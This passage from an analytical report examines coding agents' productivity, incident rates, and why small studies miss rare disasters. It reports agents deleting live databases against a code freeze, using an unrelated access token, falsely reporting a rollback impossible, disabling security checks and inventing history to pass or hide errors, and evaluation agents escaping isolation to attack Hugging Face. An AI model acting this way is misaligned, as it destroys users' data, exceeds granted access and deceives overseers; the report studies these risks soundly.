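| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

The new incident figures are at least plausible together because they imply that the number of pull requests nearly doubled (2.254/1.145 ≈ 1.97), which is in line with what happened at Spotify and at He and colleagues' company.

Faros interprets the 14.5% rise as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. It also suggests that changes may be safer than when teams first adopted AI, but the figure doesn't support that. It is still an increase, and its starting point may already include damage from the first wave of adoption. By March 2026, most developers in 80% of the teams were using AI tools every week, so even the low-use quarters in the later data probably involve a good deal of AI. Part of the drop from 242.7% to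 14.5% could also be an artefact, if averaging or a change in the sample inflated the first number.

The average time to resolve an incident rose by 25.8%. If this figure and the monthly incident figure apply to the same teams, total hours spent in incidents rose to about 2.8 times their previous level (2.254 × 1.258). A firm that looked only at incidents per pull request would see an increase of 14.5%.

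Alongside its own data, Faros cites a survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, 78% of organisations reported more production incidents, while 94% of leaders rated AI-written code above human-written code at review. Both findings can be true if the volume of code causes the incidents, or if reviewers miss faults that appear only when the code runs.

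### Google's return calculator

A count of incidents doesn't tell a firm whether AI is worth buying. Google's example of downtime costs belongs to a larger calculator that puts both gains and failures into money. The sample firm has 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each, and its software brings in $100 million a year. AI saves each person a net 12.5% of their time, or about an hour a day. Over the first year, the calculation runs as follows:

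```
Value
  time saved:        500 × $176,000 × 12.5%            = $11,000,000
  extra features:    6 × 33% × 0.5% × $100,000,000     =    $990,000
  added downtime:    (50 × 5% − 56 × 6%) × 4 × $100,000 =  −$344,000
  total                                                = $11,646,000

Investment
  tools, training:   500 × $9,930 + $100,000           =  $5,065,000
  learning period:   500 × $176,000 × 15% × 3/12       =  $3,300,000
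  total                                                =  $8,365,000

First-year benefit                                     =  $3,281,000
```

The return is 39% of the investment. In the features line, the firm releases six more features than before, a third of them succeed, and each success raises revenue by 0.5%. During the three-month learning period, the firm loses 15% of its engineering capacity.

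Almost all of the value comes from time saved. Google assumes that the firm keeps its staff and gives them other work, which spares it from hiring more people, so the $11 million isn't cash. Some of that work may be building the extra features, so the calculation could count part of the benefit twice, as Google acknowledges.

In the downtime line, more releases and a higher change failure rate raise the expected number of failures by less than one a year, from 2.5 to 3.36. A real firm of this size could not tell from a single year's records whether its failure rate had changed.

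The $100,000 hourly cost of downtime is also uncertain. Google mentions that a firm could divide its yearly revenue by the hours in a year, although this involves many assumptions. For the sample firm, that gives about $11,400 an hour, which would reduce the cost of the added downtime from $344,000 to $39,000.

Google's calculation assumes that recovery takes four hours with or without AI. If recovery time rose by 25.8%, as in Faros' later data, the added downtime would cost about $691,000, twice the original figure. That is still small compared with $11 million, so a moderate worsening in ordinary failures would not overturn the sample result.

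The cost of tools could turn the sample firm's first-year benefit into a loss. The firm pays $330 a year per person for AI licences and usage. By April 2026, He and colleagues' company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. At that rate, tools for the sample firm's 500 staff would cost almost $5 million more a year, and the firm would lose money in the first year unless heavier use also saved more than an hour a day.

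### Losses outside the calculator

The calculator treats every failure as downtime, so the cost depends only on how long the outage lasts and the cost per hour. A data breach that never interrupts the service therefore costs nothing. Permanent data loss costs $400,000 if the service is back in four hours, the same as an outage of that length that leaves no lasting damage.

Claims by customers and other third parties are hard to include for the same reason. A firm could add an allowance for compensation to the hourly cost of downtime, but the compensation owed for leaked medical records depends on whose records leaked and how many, and has little to do with how long a website was down.

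The average recovery time would reflect very long outages if the firm knew the true average. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures last four hours and the other lasts 400. The average is then almost eight hours, so the added downtime costs about $685,000. But at 2.5 failures a year, the firm would expect a 400-hour outage only once in 40 years. Its records would probably show an average of four hours, and it would enter that number in good faith.

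Even the correct average would understate losses if the cost per hour rises as an outage continues. Customers may wait out a one-hour outage, but after two weeks some will have moved to a competitor and others may have a right to cancel their contracts.

These omissions matter because the margin is limited: a single additional loss of about $3.3 million would cancel the sample firm's first-year benefit.

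Google describes the calculation as a "high-uncertainty estimate" intended to start a conversation and says that the calculator includes only the major effects of AI. It regards the link between extra releases and revenue as speculative, and invites firms to set any benefit they doubt to zero. Google sells AI tools and consulting, so it has an interest in showing a positive return. Faros similarly has an interest in showing that AI-written code needs monitoring.

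To allow for uncertainty, Google suggests a conservative scenario in which a firm multiplies the value by, for example, 0.8 and the costs by 1.5. The sample firm then loses about $3.2 million in its first year. But the value includes the cost of added downtime, so multiplying it by 0.8 also reduces that cost, from $344,000 to about $275,000. The conservative scenario therefore assumes less harm from failures than the central one. The optimistic scenario multiplies the value by 1.2, which raises the downtime cost to about $413,000. A firm that wants to test its exposure to failures should vary the failure rate, duration and cost separately.

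### Is the instability temporary?

Google expects instability to decline as organisations adapt. It describes adoption as a "J-Curve", in which performance first dips while people learn the tools, check AI output and adjust their testing and review, then rises above its old level. Better automated testing and smaller releases should make the dip shallower. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

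DORA's surveys support part of this account. Dubach, in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, reports that in 2024 each increase of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. By 2025 the association with throughput had become positive, but the association with stability was still negative. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI improves throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". So throughput recovered first, but these surveys don't show stability recovering. They can't rule it out either, because new teams keep adopting AI and the tools keep changing, so average stability could stay poor even if each team improved with experience.

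Faros' figures don't settle whether there was a recovery. Incidents per pull request rose more slowly, but monthly incidents, repair times and unreviewed merges were all still rising. Faros also disputes DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team, reporting that quality fell just as much in organisations that already had strong practices before AI (Faros).

Google says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable. Its calculator applies the three-month limit only to lost working time and raises the failure rate for the whole year. This is more cautious than limiting both to three months, but even a short period of instability can matter. If the risk of a severe incident doubles for three months and then returns to normal, the expected number of such incidents that year rises by 25%. Later improvements to a firm's processes will not recover customer data lost during those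 months.

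## What severe failures have coding agents caused, and how often?

In the best-known severe failures, a coding agent with access to live data deleted it during a routine task. Accounts of these failures can include harms that delivery measures leave out, such as permanent data loss or customers having to stop work. However, most accounts come from the affected developer or company, and few give a cost. Researchers and security firms have collected hundreds of reported failures, but they don't know how many tasks agents completed without one.

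### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The agent ran unauthorised commands, according to Al Hasan and Biswas. Jason Lemkin, the investor whose app it was, said a rollback restored the data after the agent had reported that it could not. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

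In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, a test copy of the system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single request deleted everything in nine seconds (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

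PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such a deletion, and its backups didn't help because they were in the same volume. Crane also blamed failures at two vendors. Railway later worked to restore the data, which supports Crane's account that it was deleted. The explanation of why it happened is weaker because it relies partly on the agent's own report, as *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns.

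Accounts conflict on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. According to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some clients' business, but PocketOS eventually got its data back. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". But the OECD's incident monitor lists "significant data loss" in an AI-generated summary (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev (2026) also write in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that recovery took more than two days, relied partly on a three-month-old backup and left some recent data permanently lost. These two accounts of data loss probably draw on reports from before Railway recovered the data. Anyone estimating severity from them would record a permanent loss where there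 may have been only a long outage.

A similar deletion in July 2026 did much less harm because the database belonged to a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, retells the developer's Reddit post, the only source for the story. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran a tool that compares versions of a database's structure, using a scratch database that it always clears first. The agent gave the tool the live database's address as the scratch database, so the tool reset all 22 tables.

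The agent reported its mistake within minutes. The developer recovered only part of the content from backups and other copies, and had to rebuild the site and refill the database. At a company with paying customers, the same command could have caused a severe loss.

In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that an agent deleted about 48,000 live working files in under two minutes, along with the project's history. The agent was repairing software for analysing past stock-option prices, and most of its tasks went well. While rebuilding a test environment, it mistook junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

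The incident also damaged the project's Git repository, which made past versions of the files unrecoverable. Developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. SC Media UK takes the story from TechRadar and doesn't identify the project or estimate the loss.

### The missing television series

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed the same day.

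TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, but the series needs a new edit, and its premiere has moved from 22 November into 2027. Priestley gives no evidence beyond TV4's statements, so the denial also rests on one party's word, though that party is named. The case shouldn't count as an established agent failure.

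If TV4 is right, the loss should be counted in the baseline of human failures. Newspapers in several countries probably would not have covered an ordinary mistaken deletion at a production company, so press reports are a poor basis for comparing agents with people.

### Amazon's outages

Halamish and Tokarev summarise a press report that Amazon's cloud division had at least two disruptions in 2025 linked to its own coding agents, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In one, an agent troubleshooting a problem chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in a service customers use to analyse their cloud costs. Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to the outages.

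Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

The two accounts of the 13-hour outage could both be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that it can carry out only if its permissions are too loose. Amazon sells both agents, and outsiders can't check either account without its internal records.

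### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, agents in an internal evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the evaluation (Cyera, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III*, 2026). No human had directed them to do so. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

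The intrusion happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it doesn't belong in a failure rate for ordinary programming tasks. But it shows that agents' failures may not be independent. If each agent had a small, independent chance of joining an attack, it would be practically impossible for 700 of them to join the same one. An analyst also has to decide whether to count the intrusion as one incident or 700 failures.

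The eventual cost may take years to establish. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Reported failures on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas compiled the most careful collection of ordinary failures, with 547 confirmed. They searched 16,586 problem reports from the public pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, leaving 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact.

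The severity scale has five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code, or wasting $2,400 on cloud services |
| 4, high | Severe harm that people can undo with extensive manual work | Inventing a project history to conceal errors |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security checks to get past failing tests |
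| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Unjustified restructuring |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | No immediate operational effect |

The researchers rated 150 failures critical and 176 high, together 326, or about 60%. The scale helps a tool-maker decide what to fix, but its grades don't measure financial loss. The $2,400 cloud bill is rated critical because nobody can get the money back, while a much costlier outage could be rated only high if engineers eventually repaired everything.

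Many of the failures caused more than one kind of harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found system degradation in 411 cases, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session, and the user reported that this compromised 23 days of work.

Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65% of the failures. The data can't establish Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy. Of the reported bug-fixing failures, 65.1% were rated high or critical, whereas more than half of those in documentation were rated medium or lower. Both figures measure the severity of reported failures. If agents fix bugs far more often than they write documentation, bug fixing could produce most of the reports and still have a lower failure rate per task.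 Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate such rates.

### Cyera's collection

Cyera, which sells data-security products, searched more widely. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident-database entries, press reports and discussion threads. They used a language model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases of damage by AI agents, 188 of which directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

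The 188 cases are not all failures of coding agents, since the collection also covers trading agents, stalled robotaxis and an exposed customer database behind a company's chatbot. Its categories contain 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain how that total relates to the 188 or the 344.

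Deletion is the largest category of real-world damage, with 65 cases. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive while running unsupervised for 40 minutes.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 reported cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they link to the wider adoption of coding agents. The increase does not show that the risk per task rose, because more use would produce more incidents even if agents were becoming safer, and growing press interest would produce more reports. Cyera, which published the study, also benefits if customers think the danger is growing. It launched a product called Agent Guardian a few months after the study.

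### Failures in 20,574 sessions

Collections of failures leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included them in its analysis of 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model looked for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed those that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

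In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. Examples of the latter include publishing a release without permission and deleting work that the developer had not saved to the project's history. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as an online service.

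Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900. This is the closest available figure to a rate of serious failure, but it is not a rate of catastrophe, because damage that is hard to reverse may still cost little. Tang and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any of the 11 episodes.

The count of 11 hard-to-reverse cases is uncertain. The language model's severity ratings matched the human verdict in only 64 of the 100 episodes the researchers checked. A random sample of 100 would usually contain none of the rarest cases, so this check gives little idea of how well the model identifies them. If it had missed one hard-to-reverse case in every 1,000 episodes, the true total would be 27. For another 0.91% of episodes, about 147, the log did not show whether any damage had occurred.

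The sample also contains only developers who made their logs public, so it underrepresents private company projects, where an agent is more likely to reach customer data. Many of the logs were files inside the project, so an agent that wiped a whole project could have destroyed the record of its mistake. The method also misses harm that nobody complained about during the session, such as the Azure bill.

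Tang and colleagues warn that the low share of damage doesn't show that agents are inherently safe. In 91.5% of the episodes whose ending appeared in a log, the developer had to object explicitly, and agents working unattended have no developer there to object. Among the episodes with system damage, harm to outside systems was more common with terminal agents (7.8%) than with agents in code editors (1.6%), though people use the two for different work.

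Rating sessions for overall success would probably miss these cases. *SWE-chat*, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions, also used a language model to rate how well each session met the user's request (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, and most were interruptions or work unrelated to the request. An agent can also do what the user asked and cause damage along the way.

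### Severe reports and severe tasks

About 60% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed were high or critical. This doesn't mean that 60% of agents' failures are severe, and still less that 60% of their tasks are. People are much more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy edit, as an invented million tasks shows:

| | Number of tasks | Chance that someone reports it | Reports |
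|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 949,900 | 0% | 0 |
| Mild failure | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Severe failure | 100 | 75% | 75 |

Of the 125 reports, 60% describe a severe failure, but only 0.2% of all failures are severe, and 0.01% of tasks end in one. If the agents had completed ten million tasks with the same failures, the reports would be the same, but the risk per task would be a tenth as high.

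The real collections differ even more. Critical cases make up 27% of the failures in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, while hard-to-reverse damage makes up 0.07% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. The definitions differ, and Tang and colleagues counted many small disagreements that nobody would report as a safety failure, so neither percentage can be used as the risk per task.

### What the reports leave out

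Even with a complete list of incidents, calculating a failure rate would require a count of the tasks in which an agent could have caused a severe failure. Total agent activity is a poor substitute, because most tasks may never give the agent access to anything valuable. A million documentation edits in an isolated environment provide almost no evidence about how often agents delete production databases. A useful denominator would be the number of tasks in which an agent held credentials for a live system, but none of these collections includes that number.

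Public reports also favour failures that make good stories. The PocketOS deletion spread widely because it took nine seconds and the agent wrote a "confession" afterwards. A leaked password is less likely to be reported because, as Halamish and Tokarev point out, a company may contain the leak quietly or never notice it. They think they are seeing only a fraction of the problem, which is plausible, though their employer has a commercial interest in that claim.

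The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed organisations and found that 65% had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in a year, according to Claw Times. Financial losses were among the consequences for 35%. The survey covers all kinds of agents and counts a trivial data exposure the same as a ruinous one. It also relies on respondents to decide whether an agent was the cause, which TV4 and Aftonbladet's sources disagreed about.

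Duplicate reports can inflate the counts. Al Hasan and Biswas removed reports that appeared to describe the same incident, but both they and Cyera used Claude Code's public problem reports, so adding their totals could count some failures twice. In Cyera's collection, Halamish and Tokarev list three separate cases of agents stuck in loops, each with a $47,000 bill. These may be three incidents or retellings of one.

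Missing incidents make the incident count too low, while duplicates and disputed cases make it too high, and the net effect is unknown. Exposure is also unknown, so the true rate could be far above or below any figure based on public reports.

### Shared causes

In most of these cases, the agent's mistake did serious damage because of another weakness in the setup, such as a broad access token or a backup stored beside the original. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed research and practitioners' records and found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. In one case, a database incident, the agent could reach both the live data and the data needed for recovery.

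Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 sampled failures to the language model and six to the software around it. They treat this split as preliminary because public reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did.

To calculate the net productivity of agents, an organisation needs to compare them with the human baseline under its actual permissions and backups, but it doesn't need to divide the blame for failures. Suppose an overly broad access token would lead developers to delete a live database once in 50 years, and agents to do so once in five. If each deletion costs $1 million, agents add $180,000 a year in expected losses, even though the token contributes to every deletion.

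Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage is therefore incomplete, because people using other tools might have caused such outages less often.

Shared causes also limit how far one company's experience applies to another. In the example, if separate backups cut the cost of each deletion to $50,000, agents add only $9,000 a year in expected losses, a twentieth as much, even though they behave the same way.

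### What the failures cost

Most of the published costs are bills for cloud services or AI usage:

| Incident | Reported loss | Cost given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure infrastructure | Unnecessary cloud services for six months | $2,400 | User's report on GitHub |
| Coding agent repeating a failed step | AI usage over three hours | $4,200 | Halamish and Tokarev, who don't name the victim |
| Three agents stuck in loops | AI or other service charges | $47,000 each | Halamish and Tokarev, who don't name the victims |
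| PocketOS | Outage of more than 30 hours; permanent data loss disputed | None | Founder's account and press reports |
| 48,000 files | Files and project history | None | Second-hand press report |
| Personal website | 22 database tables, partly restored | None | Developer's Reddit post |
| Amazon's cost-analysis service | Outage of about 13 hours | None | Press report, with the cause disputed by Amazon |

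None of these amounts comes with independent verification. They are also a poor guide to the cost of other failures. For a bill, the total is on the bill, whereas the cost of a deletion includes staff time, lost customers and work that nobody can recreate. The five bills average about $29,500, but if the three for $47,000 are the same bill, the average falls to about $17,900. Neither average includes any of the deletions or outages in the table.

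Some reported sums are not losses. In one of Cyera's cases, Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-pegged digital currency between two of a user's own accounts without permission, but the user still had the money.

The length of an outage is known, but its cost usually isn't. At $1,000 an hour, 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS would have cost $30,000. At the $100,000 an hour in Google's example, which is probably much too high for a small company, it would have cost $3 million. Neither figure includes the business that the car rental companies lost while they couldn't use PocketOS's software.

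## Why would an ordinary productivity study miss a rare disaster?

Most productivity studies are far too small to measure how often coding agents cause disasters, and their methods would hide much of the loss even if a disaster happened during one. In principle, a large enough study could measure the incident rate, because its researchers would know how many tasks it covered. Public reports of agent failures can't provide that rate because nobody knows how many tasks the failures came from.

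### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same probability p of ending in a severe incident, and tasks don't affect one another. One task avoids an incident with probability 1 − p, so n tasks all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n.

Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse about once per 1,900 sessions. If each task in Becker and colleagues' trial for METR had carried that risk, there would have been a 93% chance of seeing no such damage in the 136 tasks on which developers could use AI. If a disaster occurred on average once per million pull requests, even the 196,212 that He and colleagues collected would have had an 82% chance of including none.

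The formula also gives the highest rate that an event-free record leaves plausible. This is the p at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

After n tasks without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero.

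| Record | Tasks | Upper bound if no severe event had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, tasks with AI allowed | 136 | 2.2% |
| METR's first trial, all tasks | 246 | 1.2% |
| METR's second trial | 800 | 0.4% |
| He and colleagues' pull requests | 196,212 | 1 in 65,000 |
| Hypothetical study | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The bounds for the published studies are hypothetical too. They assume that no severe event occurred, but none of the studies systematically looked for one. The bound of 1 in 65,000 is also too favourable to agents, because many of the pull requests date from before the company's developers had adopted AI.

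*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a study of n tasks would notice only a share d of severe incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate rises to about 3/(d × n). With d at 10%, an event-free record of 196,212 pull requests would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 6,500. If the researchers had no way of noticing severe incidents, studying more tasks would not help.

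If each pull request has a 1 in 65,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, the average loss is about $150 per pull request, which could easily exceed what the agent saved. But a team that merges 10,000 pull requests a year would need 300 years without such a loss to show that the rate is below one in a million.

### Comparing agents with people

Net productivity depends on how much agents change the risk, so a study has to compare two rates. Suppose researchers observe n tasks with agents and n without, with incident rates p1 and p0. The expected difference in the number of incidents is n(p1 − p0), and chance variation in that difference has a standard deviation of about √(n(p1 + p0)). For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level (one-sided), the expected difference has to be about 2.49 standard deviations:

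```
n × (p1 − p0) = 2.49 × √(n × (p1 + p0))
n = 6.2 × (p1 + p0) / (p1 − p0)²

if agents double the rate (p1 = 2 × p0):   n ≈ 18.6 / p0
```

If developers cause a severe incident once in a million tasks and agents double that rate, a study needs 18.6 million tasks in each group to detect the increase, or about 37 million in total. That is 12 times as many as it takes to show that a single rate is no higher than one in a million. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 340 million tasks in each group.

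A trial the size of METR's couldn't detect a doubling in the rate of failures much more common than disasters. If agents raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 tasks, a trial of 136 tasks done with AI and 110 done without it would have a 68% chance of recording no failures in either group.

Drug researchers face the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller's effect on the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, so they added a control group of similar size, and another group from a different period to improve the statistical power.

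The best-known calculation of this kind is for driverless cars, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

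These figures treat the human death rate as known exactly. Kalra and Paddock note that it is uncertain and changes over time, and that accounting for this would require even more miles. For coding agents, the human baseline is much less certain, because nobody keeps a national count of databases that developers delete by mistake.

Larger fleets would shorten the wait. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, cites Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles for the driving needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. The fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far, but 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14.

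Amplifying's count of agent activity on GitHub suggests that coding agents already do enough work for such a calculation. But researchers lack a record of which tasks led to a severe loss, and a comparable record for developers working without agents.

### Tasks that fail together

All these calculations assume independent tasks. In practice, one developer's tasks share a computer, a set of permissions and a backup system, so they tend to be safe or dangerous together. Statisticians allow for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

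```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Here m is the number of tasks per group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. METR's first trial had 16 developers, who averaged about 15 tasks each. If r were 0.1, the 246 tasks would carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the hypothetical upper bound would rise from 1.2% to 3%.

Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained very little of the variation in task time once they accounted for each task's forecast length. This gave them some reason to treat the tasks as separate observations. The finding may not hold for incidents, because two developers who work at the same speed can have very different backups.

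Clustering matters most when a large study covers one organisation. Suppose one company in 20 has a setup in which an agent destroys important data on 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the other 19 are safe. Across all companies the rate is 1 in 20,000, so 200,000 independent tasks would include about ten such incidents. But a study of 200,000 tasks at one randomly chosen company would have a 95% chance of including none.

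Agents that share a model might work safely until an unusual condition arises, such as a partial failure at a cloud provider, and then make the same mistake in thousands of places at once. For risks like this, the length of a study matters more than the number of tasks. If the condition arises once in three years on average, a 115-day study like Murphy-Hill and colleagues' has a 90% chance of missing it, whether it covers a thousand tasks or a million.

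### What reliability engineers found

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Using the same formula, (1 − p)^n, they calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

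Removing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rates at which six experimental programs had improved with debugging. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

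Most organisations don't need coding agents to be that reliable. If an agent gains $100 per task and a severe incident costs $5 million, the gains cover the expected losses as long as fewer than 1 in 50,000 tasks cause an incident. Showing this would take about 150,000 independent tasks without an incident, which is expensive but possible. If an incident costs $1 billion, it would take about 30 million tasks.

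Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period implies about the future. They worked in hours of operation, but the result also applies to tasks. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next t tasks will be free of failures, after n failure-free tasks, is

```
n / (n + t)
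```

After 10,000 tasks without a disaster, the chance that the next 10,000 will also pass without one is only 50%. For the next 90,000, it is 10%.

An assessor who already had good reason to think the system safe could be more confident than testing alone would justify. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the assessor can test for only a thousand hours and wants to be 50% confident that the system will run for a million hours without failing, nearly all of that confidence has to come from the earlier belief. With a coding agent, the belief might rest on knowing that the agent has no credentials for live systems. A few months without an accident would add little to the assessor's confidence.

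Some engineers hoped to get around the problem by combining several programs. If three separately written versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, a system that follows the majority should fail on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make another fail too.

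The same thing could happen when one AI model checks another's work. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive on 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a reviewing model misses 1 in 1,000 of the destructive commands that testers plant. Multiplying the two gives a disaster rate of one in a million tasks. But if both models misread the same situations, the reviewer might miss 1 in 10 of the agent's real mistakes, and the rate would be 1 in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of recording no disaster at that rate, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

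### Losses that a larger sample would still miss

Adding more tasks would not help a study account for rare disasters if its design excluded disasters or left out the damage they caused. METR's first trial had several design features that did this, although most suited its purpose of measuring time.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test results apply only to the conditions of the test. Becker and colleagues took their tasks from open-source repositories and asked developers to split up any that would take longer than two hours. The developers described the tasks as normal work but on the small side. Fixing a bug in an open-source library seldom requires access to a company's live database, so most of these tasks probably couldn't have caused a disaster like PocketOS's. Some risk remained because Cursor's agent could run any command on the developer's own computer.

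The trial also had almost no follow-up, because the recorded time ended at the merge. For 27 tasks, the review had not finished when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues filled in the missing post-review times with the average for tasks with the same AI access. That is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing unusual happened on those tasks.

The statistics would have shrunk a disaster further. Becker and colleagues estimated AI's effect using the logarithm of each task's time:

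```
log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error
```

Averaging the logarithms of task times keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. This is usually desirable, but it can hide a rare disaster. If 99 tasks take two hours each and one takes 200 hours because the agent wiped the developer's computer, the ordinary average is almost 4 hours, 99% higher than if every task had taken two hours. The average based on logarithms is less than 5% higher.

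The conversion to a percentage change in mean time also assumes that the error doesn't depend on whether the developer could use AI. Rare disasters that happen only with AI would violate this assumption. As a check, Becker and colleagues compared ordinary averages, which gave a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%. They attribute the gap to slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and nothing in their account suggests a disaster. Still, the ordinary average would have reflected a disaster much better, at least the part that took up the developer's own hours.

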